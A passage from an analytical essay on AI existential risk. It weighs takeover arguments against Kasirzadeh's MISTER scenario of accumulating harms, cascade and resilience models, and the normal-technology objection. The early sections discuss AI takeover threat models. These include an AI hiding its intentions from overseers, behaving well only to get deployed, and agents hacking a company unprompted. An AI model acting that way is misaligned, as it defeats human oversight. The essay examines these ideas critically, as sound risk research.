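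The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

So the best outside judgment is that these models probably couldn't take and keep control, whatever their goals. That is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives little reason to trust more capable ones. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder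 to measure. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

### Unreliable agents

Skorburg sees the unreliability of AI agents as another safeguard. A takeover would require sufficiently reliable AI, and he argues that reliability has improved much more slowly than capability. He illustrates the difference with a model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, but its chance of succeeding all four times is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

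Some real results look like the second case. In one test of tax work that Skorburg cites, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt but were right five times in a row only 29% of the time. That is almost exactly 0.78⁵, the rate expected if each attempt failed independently. He also cites Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Companies limit their agents accordingly. For example, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed agents they could measure take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

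Skorburg thinks the same weakness makes slower harm more likely. One way to make a machine reliable is to simplify the world around it. Waymo, for example, first deployed its driverless cars in suburban Phoenix, which has new roads laid out in a grid and predictably sunny weather. Skorburg expects organizations to rebuild human work around AI in a similar way, and he thinks the most plausible existential risk comes from handovers that people can't easily reverse.

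However, the safeguard against takeover depends on the task. An AI looking for a way into a computer network may need to succeed only once in a thousand tries, but one hiding its intentions from its overseers may have to succeed every time. Skorburg writes that AI improves fastest at work where a computer can check the results, and much more slowly in open-ended social and political settings. Hacking is closer to the work a computer can check, while keeping a government fooled is closer to the open-ended kind.

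Skorburg accepts that the gap between capability and reliability "won't stay open forever". As it closes, the chance of a successful takeover may rise suddenly. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed more than a third of the time. This calculation is crude, since real agents can correct some of their mistakes and their opponents can adapt. But it suggests that a seemingly small improvement in reliability could remove most of the protection that unreliability provides.

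Better reliability also wouldn't give an AI better goals. Carlsmith worried more about AI that behaves well whenever that helps it get deployed than about AI too erratic to be useful. A more reliable agent would botch less work, which should reduce one source of slow harm, but people would also trust it with more. The handovers Skorburg fears would then continue, and those same handovers prepare the takeover in Cotra's scenario. Skorburg's trade-off between the two dangers therefore lasts only while agents remain unreliable. After that, both dangers could grow together, unless developers have learned to control what the agents are trying to do.

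## Scenarios in which separate AI harms combine

The accumulative pathway doesn't require any AI to seek power or resist shutdown. Kasirzadeh wrote a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", to show how ordinary AI harms might still bring down a civilization. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. A perfect storm is a rare combination of events that people could handle one at a time but that together cause a disaster.

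### The perfect storm MISTER

In Kasirzadeh's 2040, AI assistants and agents run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

In this scenario, manipulation is pervasive. AI produces propaganda tailored to each person's prejudices, and fake evidence is so common that reasonable public debate has become nearly impossible. AI assistants adapt their persuasion to people's responses, and people they have misled once are easier to mislead again.

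In one scenario, criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities. Later they link the devices into networks called botnets and use them to attack power grids and communication networks, flooding these targets with traffic until they stop working. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.

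Surveillance in democracies has come to resemble surveillance in authoritarian states. Kasirzadeh mentions real precedents, including governments' use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland. Citizens censor themselves when they think someone may be watching, even if nobody is.

Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few of the promised new jobs appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centered one, with separate technology and financial systems, and AI trading makes markets more volatile.

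Rights infringement covers invasions of privacy, discriminatory profiling and suppression of dissent. Much of this repeats the section on surveillance, so the five headings describe fewer than five separate causes.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Kasirzadeh doesn't say who launches it. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that they hinder efforts to restore order. AI systems that used to make only minor errors begin to fail in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh describes irreversible collapse as a real possibility but doesn't narrate it.

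### How well the links are supported

The scenario depends on harms that make one another worse. The table lists the main links between these harms and the support Kasirzadeh gives for each. "Cited" means she refers to published work on the link, here or earlier in her paper. "Argued" means she explains how the link would work, and "asserted" means she says little more than that it happens.

| What makes what worse | Because | Support |
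|---|---|---|
| Manipulation makes later manipulation worse | People whom AI has misled once are easier to mislead again | Cited |
| Surveillance makes public debate worse | People who may be under observation censor themselves | Cited |
| Surveillance makes democracy weaker | Citizens resist it, and governments respond with more control | Cited |
| Automation makes inequality worse | People with resources gain, while displaced workers find no new jobs | Cited, but not for the figures |
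| Trading algorithms make market swings worse | They react to market signals, and so to one another, at great speed | Cited |
| Insecure devices make attacks on infrastructure worse | Attackers can combine them into botnets | Argued |
| Blackouts make the economy worse | Essential services stop, and markets are already unstable | Asserted |
| Economic collapse makes unrest worse | People protest and riot as the systems they rely on fail | Asserted |
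| Earlier disinformation makes the blackouts worse | Divided people hinder the recovery | Asserted |
| The crisis makes AI failures worse | Markets and rules change too quickly for the systems | Asserted |
| Breakdown at home makes war more likely | Governments can't coordinate, and some act out of desperation or opportunism | Asserted |

Kasirzadeh cites sources only for steps that come before the attack on the grids, and asserts the later steps, which turn several bad trends into one collapse, without support. Kasirzadeh does cite research on how failures spread through connected networks, including the large blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe. That research makes it more plausible that one power station's failure could bring down others, but not that a blackout would lead to a war.

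Some of her citations also support less than she claims. She writes that Murray and colleagues found self-censorship "correlating directly" with AI surveillance across multiple societies. Their study was qualitative and covered Uganda and Zimbabwe, so it can explain how surveillance changes what people are willing to say but can't measure a correlation. For the deadlier pathogens, she cites work on using AI to design compounds similar to VX, a chemical nerve agent that doesn't spread from person to person. She gives no source for the 40% of jobs or the 70% of wealth, so these figures are details of a story rather than forecasts.

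Removing one harm at a time also helps show how much each contributes to the outcome. The collapse would happen the same way without the pathogens, because nobody in the scenario releases one. The job losses presumably make the riots worse, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say so. Disinformation matters more, because people who trusted one another might restore power before the wars began. The grid attack matters most, and it might cause a catastrophe even in a much more stable world. The scenario would be better evidence for the accumulative pathway if more of its harms were necessary for the collapse to happen.

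### Other ways to connect the same harms

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen start with many of the same harms but connect them to existing dangers. Their diagram has current AI on one side and six sources of existential risk on the other, including nuclear weapons, pandemics and misaligned AI. Arrows link the two sides through social media, cybersecurity, and the relations among states, corporations and citizens.

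In a pandemic, for example, recommender systems might spread false claims about vaccines, leading fewer people to follow health advice and more to die. An AI arms race might make a nuclear first strike more likely, encourage developers to skip safety work, and take money and attention away from addressing other dangers. AI is only a contributing cause in each case, and neither case requires all of the harms to occur at once.

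Surveillance is an exception because, if it allowed a repressive regime to control the world permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even without a pandemic or war. In MISTER, surveillance contributes less directly, by weakening society before the collapse.

The two accounts differ even more over cybersecurity. In MISTER, a cyberattack sets off the final collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not consider cybersecurity a primary risk factor for any of their six dangers. They think it matters only through its effect on relations between states, for example by making attack easier than defense and so raising tensions. Their 2022 view looks less convincing since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own, although that break-in at one company was still far less severe than a blackout on three continents.

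Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that comparing harms by counting the arrows in their diagram is speculative at best, since the arrows don't show how large each effect is. By that count, tensions between states seem especially important because they affect five of the six dangers, while AI's effect on relations between states and citizens contributes only to the risk of a repressive regime. But the diagram uses the same kind of arrow to link international tension to nuclear war as it does to link AI to environmental disaster through the energy used to train models. Their example of the latter is a language model whose training emitted 300 metric tons of carbon dioxide, which is negligible on a global scale. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

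Chin takes a third approach, dividing each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence to find points where someone could intervene. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labor, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Because people want capable AI, Chin expects most prevention to come later in the pathway, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their basic needs.

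Chin's gradual loss of control pathway is easier to follow than MISTER, but it includes much less interaction. Chin classes it as non-linear, yet the steps in the worked example follow a single sequence. Chin treats cyberattacks and international conflict as separate pathways, and adds that several pathways could unfold at once in a "polycrisis", a term that also fits MISTER, but doesn't model how they would affect one another.

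Chin's paper also describes this pathway inconsistently. In the main text, the harm can come from AI that succeeds or fails at its task, and it can be a direct effect of AI or a consequence of other effects, such as political instability after mass unemployment. The summary table lists only competent AI and direct effects. MISTER fits the main text much better, because its AI systems persuade people too well and also break down in hospitals, and nearly everything after the blackouts results from an earlier effect. Chin assigns no probabilities to any pathway.

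### Missing resistance

People in the MISTER scenario do very little to change its course. Automation eliminates 40% of jobs in just over a decade, but no strike, election or new law slows it down. In August 2026 Jedlička criticized both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment for this kind of passivity. He argues that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, and leave out counterbalancing feedback.

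Jedlička wants scenarios to include several social mechanisms. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does. His example is a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank will fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Another mechanism is organized resistance, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, or when screenwriters more recently went on strike over AI. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or freedom because of it.

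Institutions also matter because an early decision can fix a technology's course for a long time, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge to use. The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects its effects to arrive at different speeds in different places. Finally, he includes people's personal relationships with AI, citing a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Some people may defend AI because they are attached to it, and others may rebel because they feel it limits their freedom.

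Jedlička proposes treating the future as a set of branching paths rather than writing another scenario. On these paths, a revolt or a regulation can change what happens next. He also introduces the social singularity, an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one. For example, a public convinced that superintelligence was near might force governments to stop its development. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings, or that governments might suppress a revolt and become more entrenched.

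He has found a real gap in MISTER. Kasirzadeh explains why a basic income fell short but not why every other response failed, and a catastrophe that takes over ten years to build gives people many chances to respond. A convincing version would describe some of those attempts and show why they failed.

However, Jedlička overstates his case that Kasirzadeh's wider account describes a smooth, unopposed decline. She allows for partial recoveries, and her claim that societies lose their ability to correct themselves makes sense only if they had it to begin with. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, although this only leads to more surveillance. MISTER includes rival economic blocs, riots and wars, but these conflicts make the damage worse and never change the development of AI. Jedlička's criticism applies much better to gradual disempowerment.

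It is also unclear whether adding Jedlička's mechanisms would make collapse less likely. The bank run he uses as an example is a reinforcing feedback loop, and a similar panic during a blackout would make things worse. He warns that political polarization could escalate in the same way. Differences between countries might help, since the two blocs in MISTER use separate systems and one attack might not work on both. But the same split makes cooperation harder after the attack. Jedlička admits that his framework isn't a complete predictive model, and he leaves later research to specify when each mechanism would be decisive. He gives good reasons to doubt that events would follow Kasirzadeh's scenario, but not yet to think that the danger is small.

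### Multiplying the links

Even if every link in MISTER were plausible, the whole chain could be unlikely. Suppose that the scenario needs six things to happen:

1. AI harms leave societies fragile.
2. An attack blacks out large parts of three continents.
3. The blackouts wreck the world economy.
4. Unrest prevents repair.
5. Major wars follow.
6. Humanity never recovers.

If each of the six links has a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The 70% is only an illustration, and it seems far too high for some of the links, especially the last. Changing it also changes the result greatly, to 53% at 90% per link and less than 2% at 50%.

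The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" is easy to overlook. Suppose there is an even chance that societies in 2040 are badly governed or well governed. Each link has a 90% chance of holding in the badly governed world and a 50% chance in the well-governed one. The average is still 70% per link, but the chance of the whole chain is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 27%.

That is more than twice as high, because bad government makes all the links more likely at once. Under the accumulative hypothesis, harms make one another more likely, so multiplying their separate averages would mean assuming the hypothesis is false.

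The 12% also covers only one route. Collapse might instead begin with a pandemic or a financial crisis and end in the same way. Suppose there are three routes, and each link in them has a 70% chance of happening. Each route has its own first five links, and all three share only the last link, that humanity never recovers. Each route has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of getting through its first five links. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one gets that far is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)³, or about 42%. Multiplying by 70% for the last link gives about 30%.

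But adding routes can't raise the total risk above the chance that humanity never recovers from such a collapse. If that chance were only 5%, the total for all three routes would be about 2%, and more routes could raise it to at most 5%. People who disagree about the accumulative pathway may therefore learn more by arguing about recovery than by describing more ways societies could collapse.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. A six-step story about how people restored power and prevented the wars would have the same 12% probability if each step had a 70% chance. A low probability for one detailed story is a reason not to expect that exact story, but it is little evidence against the broader outcome.

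### What a scenario can establish

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that some people should write AI catastrophe scenarios and others, such as insurance underwriters, should estimate their likelihood and cost. It sees value in keeping the two groups independent. Scenarios are useful because people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already experienced, and nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has imagined. The list of possible harms from advanced AI is incomplete, whereas doctors testing a new medicine already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it.

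MISTER adds to that list, but it is too vague for anyone to price. Carpenter and colleagues quote a more specific scenario that a US government program gave to insurers in 2024, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario includes the amount of cesium, the size of the explosion and the wind direction, so insurers can work out which of their policies would have to pay out. Kasirzadeh doesn't say which power grids fail in MISTER or how long the blackouts last, though a six-hour blackout and a six-month one would have very different consequences.

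Insurers' usual mathematics would also need changes. In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, the total loss by time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The model treats the losses as independent, so a blackout would cost the same on average whether or not years of disinformation had come before it. On the accumulative hypothesis it would cost more. Carpenter and colleagues note that far more complicated models are possible, and a model of MISTER would need earlier harms to change both the likelihood and the size of later ones.

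A scenario can show that a group of claims is consistent and reveal assumptions that are easy to miss in a general argument, but it can't show that the claims are true. Kasirzadeh asserts the most important claims in MISTER without supporting them.

Researchers can test some links separately, although the results may become outdated. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organization RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack and a language model made little difference to their plans. A 2025 study that Chin cites found that newer models could give would-be attackers significant guidance. Researchers could similarly test one link in MISTER by examining whether places where people trust one another less take longer to recover from real blackouts. The result wouldn't settle whether civilization could collapse, but it would provide some evidence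 about a link that currently has none.

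## How resilience is lost and a threshold is crossed

According to the accumulative hypothesis, small harms can build up for years with little visible effect and then end in sudden collapse. The mathematics behind this idea is fairly simple and comes mostly from research on ecosystems and power grids. It is much less clear whether whole societies behave the same way.

### From a disturbance to an abrupt transition

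Kasirzadeh takes four stages from systems analysis. First, a disturbance affects one part of a system, such as when an AI model has a bug. The disturbance then spreads through a network to other systems that rely on the model. It is amplified if those systems build on the faulty output and enlarge the error, or if the effect returns to its source and grows with each cycle. Finally, the whole system may pass a threshold and change abruptly, which she compares to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

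Most disturbances die out before they cross a threshold. If each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average of five in total, counting the first, and the cascade stops. At 0.95 the average total is 20, and above one the cascade can keep growing until nothing is left to fail. A small increase in how strongly the parts affect one another can therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of initial faults.

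Kasirzadeh describes these stages only in words. She mentions catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how gradual changes cause sudden ones, but considers it too technical for her paper. So support for the later stages has to come from other research, including the work on cascades that she cites.

### Failures that spread between networks

Her main source on cascades is Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010. They modeled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that supply electricity to computers and computers that control the power stations. Each power station depends on one computer, and vice versa. A power station or computer also stops working if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. When some power stations fail, the computers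 that depend on them fail too. This cuts off other computers, and their failure shuts down more power stations. The process continues until no further failures follow or nothing is left working.

The dependence makes both networks much more fragile. If each node in a random network has *k* connections on average, a single network holds together as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive. When two such networks depend on each other, more than about 2.46/*k* of the nodes in the damaged network must survive the initial loss. With four connections per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random, but two interdependent networks collapse once one of them loses about 39%.

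In a single network, the working part shrinks smoothly to nothing as more nodes fail. But in a very large pair of coupled networks, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and none do just after it.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected nodes, which help a single network survive random failures, can become a weakness when two networks are coupled. Well-connected nodes in one network may depend on poorly connected nodes in the other that fail early. A large bank that relies on an obscure software supplier might be in this position.

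Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review with the same title, illustrate the model with a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003. In their example, the failure of one power station disables four computer servers, three more servers lose their connection, and the cascade eventually blacks out more than half of the system. They also show that making fewer nodes depend on the other network can prevent an abrupt collapse. The collapse is sudden when most nodes are dependent, but the decline is gradual again when only a tenth are. A server with its own emergency power supply, for example, can keep running without the power network.

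In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, nodes fail when they lose something they need. Kasirzadeh writes that the model shows how local failures overload other components, but it doesn't include overload. The difference matters for prevention because spare capacity protects against overload, whereas backups and manual alternatives protect against lost supplies. The model also leaves out repair, which is reasonable for a blackout that spreads in minutes but much less so for a decline that takes decades.

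### A model of lost resilience

Cascades explain how damage spreads, but explaining why the same shock should be more dangerous after years of accumulated harm requires a way to measure resilience. C. S. Holling introduced the concept to ecology in 1973, according to *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019), and later researchers defined it precisely in many different ways. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) reviews 22 measures and sorts them into engineering resilience, which concerns how long a system takes to recover from a disturbance, and ecological resilience, which concerns how large a disturbance it can survive.

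One of the simplest equations that includes both is

dx/dt = x − x³ + r.

*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (Meyer, 2015) uses dynamical systems to explain how ecosystems lose resilience. To apply this framework to the accumulative pathway, let x be how well a society's institutions function, dx/dt be how fast x is changing, and r be the conditions that support the institutions. The value of r starts at zero and falls slowly as AI harms accumulate. A shock, such as a cyberattack, is a sudden drop in x.

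When r is zero, x stays constant if it starts at 1, 0 or −1. At 1, institutions work well and recover from small disturbances. At −1 they have failed, and this state is just as stable. Zero is the threshold between the two. If a shock pushes x down to 0.5, dx/dt is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x rises back toward 1. If the shock pushes x to −0.5, dx/dt is −0.375, so x falls toward −1.

As r falls, the good state and the threshold move closer together:

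| r | Good state | Threshold | Shock needed for collapse | Recovery rate | Chance that one shock causes collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.7% |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 11% |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 59% |

The smallest shock that would cause collapse is equal to the distance from the good state to the threshold. This distance falls by almost 90%, while the functioning of institutions falls by only 37%. People who looked only at how well their institutions were working could easily miss how little protection was left.

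The recovery rate measures how quickly x returns to the good state after a small disturbance. At a rate of 2.00, half the damage takes about 0.35 units of time to repair. At 0.19, the same repair takes about 3.7 units, more than ten times as long. This slowing can sometimes be a warning sign.

The last column assumes that shock sizes follow the same exponential distribution at every value of r, with a mean of 0.2, so small shocks are more common than large ones. The chance that a shock is larger than some size s is then e^(−s/0.2). About one shock in 150 is large enough to cause collapse when r is zero, compared with about one in nine when r is −0.30 and more than half when r is −0.38.

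Most of this increase comes late. The first 0.30 of decline in r adds about ten percentage points to the chance of collapse, and the next 0.08 adds nearly fifty. An AI harm that seemed tolerable in the early years could therefore be much more dangerous later, even if the harm was the same.

Recovery time also matters when shocks come close together. At r = −0.30, a society can survive a shock of 0.3, but two such shocks at once total 0.6, which is more than the 0.45 needed for collapse. It can survive both if it has enough time to recover in between. As recovery slows, the next shock is more likely to arrive before the society has recovered enough to survive it. This is why Meyer argues that recovery rates matter even to people who care only about whether a system survives.

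The good state and the threshold meet and disappear at r = −√(4/27) ≈ −0.385. This value comes from a formula in *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping points. Below it, only the failed state remains, so x falls from about 0.58 to about −1.15 without any shock.

Restoring the old conditions doesn't undo the collapse. If r returns to zero, the good state exists again, but institutions stay near −1 because that state is also stable. They recover on their own only once r rises above +0.385. Conditions that worsened by 0.385 must therefore improve by 0.77. This is hysteresis, where undoing a change takes more than reversing its cause. In some lakes, for example, phosphorus from farms turns the water murky, and cutting phosphorus to its earlier level doesn't make the water clear again.

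Hysteresis makes recovery harder but doesn't make the damage permanent, and a large enough push could also rescue the society. With r back at zero, outside help that raised x by more than 1.00 would carry it over the threshold. At r = −0.38, the help would have to raise x by about 1.68, because the failed state has become more resilient as the good one has become less so. Resilience is therefore not always desirable, and *The need for general adaptive capacity* points out that systems theory alone can't determine when it is.

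The equation shows that a slow, steady decline can end in sudden collapse even if no single step is large. It doesn't show that AI harms will behave this way, because its two stable states come from the choice of equation. Under the simpler equation dx/dt = r − x, institutions settle at x = r and get steadily worse as r falls, with no threshold and no hysteresis. Both equations describe accumulating harm, and only evidence about real societies can show which fits better.

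### How AI could lower resilience

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe several ways AI might make systems more fragile. Their report, an expert assessment for a German research project, combines a literature review with six interviews, which they treat as illustrations rather than evidence. They focus on the environment, but most of the mechanisms could apply elsewhere.

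One way a system loses resilience is by becoming less diverse. An expert on food and water security said that "resilience is bolstered by diversification" of techniques and crops, and by quick access to a range of tools. If one method fails, people can turn to another. Efforts to improve efficiency often reduce this diversity, because a backup looks like a waste of money until someone needs it.

People can also lose the skills that a backup depends on. The same expert feared that farmers who relied on AI advice would forget traditional techniques and stop growing indigenous crops, which models trained mostly on data from large industrial farms might overlook. If the AI then failed or became too expensive, the farmers couldn't simply go back to their old methods. In the model, this would probably appear as slower recovery.

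Shared models create a different problem because many organizations can fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated AI systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all use the same system, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so ordinary reliability statistics wouldn't show the difference. Shared models make shocks larger, even if r doesn't change. If the mean shock in the earlier calculation doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of collapse at r = −0.30 would rise from 11% to 33%.

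AI can also connect systems that used to be separate. Schön and colleagues give the example of a food supply that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and deliveries, so that one fault could affect all three. An expert on the oil and gas industry described a case similar to the coupled networks of Buldyrev and colleagues. The industry uses AI for tasks ranging from exploration to leak detection, while developers of some new data centers want a direct gas connection. Gas companies and data centers would then depend on each other.

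The last mechanism is a loss of trust. AI makes false content easy to produce, and chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Schön and colleagues worry that this weakens the shared understanding people need to act together on environmental problems. Liu and colleagues include public distrust of authorities among the hidden weaknesses that could make a society more likely to succumb to a hazard. Distrust might do little harm in a normal year, but it could do a lot in an emergency, such as when a government has to tell people where to find clean water.

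Fragility may be lower than this list suggests. A company that builds waste-sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that it had given up on a single model for every recycling plant, partly because building one took so much effort. Another expert had found that a model trained at one plant failed at a different plant nearby. Such difficulties may keep AI systems more varied than the industry's concentration would imply. AI can also add diversity. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system and keeps doctors who can diagnose without it gains another way to diagnose patients, but it becomes more fragile if it stops training such doctors.

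Schön and colleagues don't measure how much resilience AI has already removed, and they say these risks are hard to quantify. The mechanisms they describe are reasons to think r might be falling, but they don't show how fast it is falling or how far it is from the threshold.

### From lakes and power grids to societies

An ecologist can measure the phosphorus in a lake and the clarity of its water, but researchers have not agreed on a similar pair of measurements for a society. Income, life expectancy, public trust and the independence of courts could all stand for x, and they can move in opposite directions, as when a country grows richer while its courts stop working. Without an agreed x, nobody can measure a threshold, so the figure of −0.385 has no counterpart in the real world.

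Kasirzadeh accepts much of this. She leaves where the thresholds lie to other research and wants researchers to test their models against historical data and experiments. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, an archaeological study, notes that researchers rarely look for signs that societies are approaching thresholds. Even models that combine societies with their environments usually treat people as an outside influence.

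Researchers did measure a social variable in at least one case. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used yearly records of construction and climate in what is now the southwestern United States. The records cover eight centuries and five major transformations, and resilience declined before four of them. This is good evidence that human societies can become fragile before they change abruptly. But these were regional societies with nothing like today's global connections. The transformations also brought new beliefs, social practices and styles of architecture, so a society that crosses a threshold may end up different without being worse off. Calling the lower state in the equation "failed" is an interpretation, because the mathematics would be the same if that state were an improvement.

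The world might also have many local thresholds and no global one. In *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks*, Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues (2019) simulated this possibility with a version of the same equation. They gave each node in a network its own threshold, pushed one randomly chosen node past it, and counted how many others followed. None followed when the links between nodes were weak, and nearly all did when the links were strong. At intermediate strengths, most cascades were either very small or very large.

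If societies work like this, a series of local collapses would be poor evidence about the chance of a global one. Weakly connected countries could fail one at a time for decades without bringing down their neighbors, but slightly stronger links could make the next failure spread almost everywhere. Krönke and colleagues also found that clusters of closely connected nodes made large cascades more likely, but that in networks with a few highly connected nodes and many poorly connected ones, even large cascades usually spared some nodes. Remote and fairly self-sufficient places might likewise survive a global collapse, which would affect whether anyone could rebuild.

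The most important difference between a lake and a society is that people can notice something going wrong and respond. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) warns against applying this kind of model too rigidly, because social systems adapt under stress and can transform themselves completely. In the equation, r falls whatever happens to x. Jedlička's complaint that people in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario do too little to resist applies here too.

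Adding a response to the model is easy. Suppose that people improve conditions in proportion to how far institutions have fallen below their original level of 1:

dx/dt = x − x³ + r + k(1 − x).

Here k is the strength of the response. When k is zero, this is the original equation, and the good state disappears at r ≈ −0.385. When k is 0.5, it lasts until r ≈ −0.64, so society can withstand about 65% more accumulated harm. When k is 1 or more, there is only one stable state, so there is no threshold or hysteresis. Institutions still get worse as harms accumulate, but they no longer collapse abruptly, and they recover if the harms are reversed.

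This version is optimistic because it assumes that people respond at once and always help. Real responses may come late, and some make things worse, as when frightened depositors start a bank run. If k is −0.2, the good state disappears sooner, at r ≈ −0.31. A sudden collapse from accumulated AI harms is therefore plausible mainly where people respond weakly, too late or in ways that add to the damage.

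## Whether societies repair the damage as fast as it builds up

The strongest objection to the accumulative pathway is that most slow problems never become catastrophes, because people notice them and act. A superintelligence might give people hours to respond, but job losses and propaganda that build up over fifteen years leave time for elections, lawsuits, strikes and new laws. Kasirzadeh replies to two other objections, that past civilizations recovered from collapse and that accumulating harms are too complex to track, but not to this one. She comes closest when she claims that societies lose their ability to correct themselves as damage builds up, which would be a good answer if it were true.

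### A race between damage and repair

The disagreement is partly about two rates. Let D be the unrepaired damage and a the damage that AI adds each year, and suppose that people repair a fifth of the outstanding damage each year. Then

dD/dt = a − 0.2D.

If a is 7.5, damage rises to 37.5 and stays there, because people are then repairing it as fast as it is added. If a is 12, damage settles at 60. Life is worse, but society does not collapse, however long the harm continues.

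The result changes if damage also weakens the institutions that do the repairing. Suppose that repair becomes less effective as D rises, and stops altogether at 200:

dD/dt = a − 0.2D(1 − D/200).

When a is 7.5, damage settles at 50, only a little worse than before. But there is now a threshold at 150, beyond which repair can't keep up and damage grows until repair stops. This society can repair at most 10 a year, when D is 100, so if a is 12, damage never settles, although it would in the first society.

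Delay can have the same effect. If a is 7.5 and nobody repairs anything for ten years, damage reaches 75, then falls back to 50 once repair begins. If nobody starts for more than twenty years, damage passes 150 and the response comes too late. The numbers are invented, but they help to show what would make repair lose:

- Nobody owns the harm. If no company or agency is clearly responsible, repair starts late.
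- The harm damages whatever would repair it, such as courts, newspapers or the tax system.
- People depend on the technology, so giving it up costs more than living with the harm. They then repair less than a fifth each year.
- The harm grows quickly, while a new law still takes years.

### Decades to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a well-developed version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, such as a better language model, from the development of products that use them and from the adoption of those products. A new model can be released overnight, but a hospital or factory has to change how it works before the model makes much difference.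 Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch beforehand. For example, a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

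Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study is more than two years old, so it is poor evidence of how far AI has spread by now.

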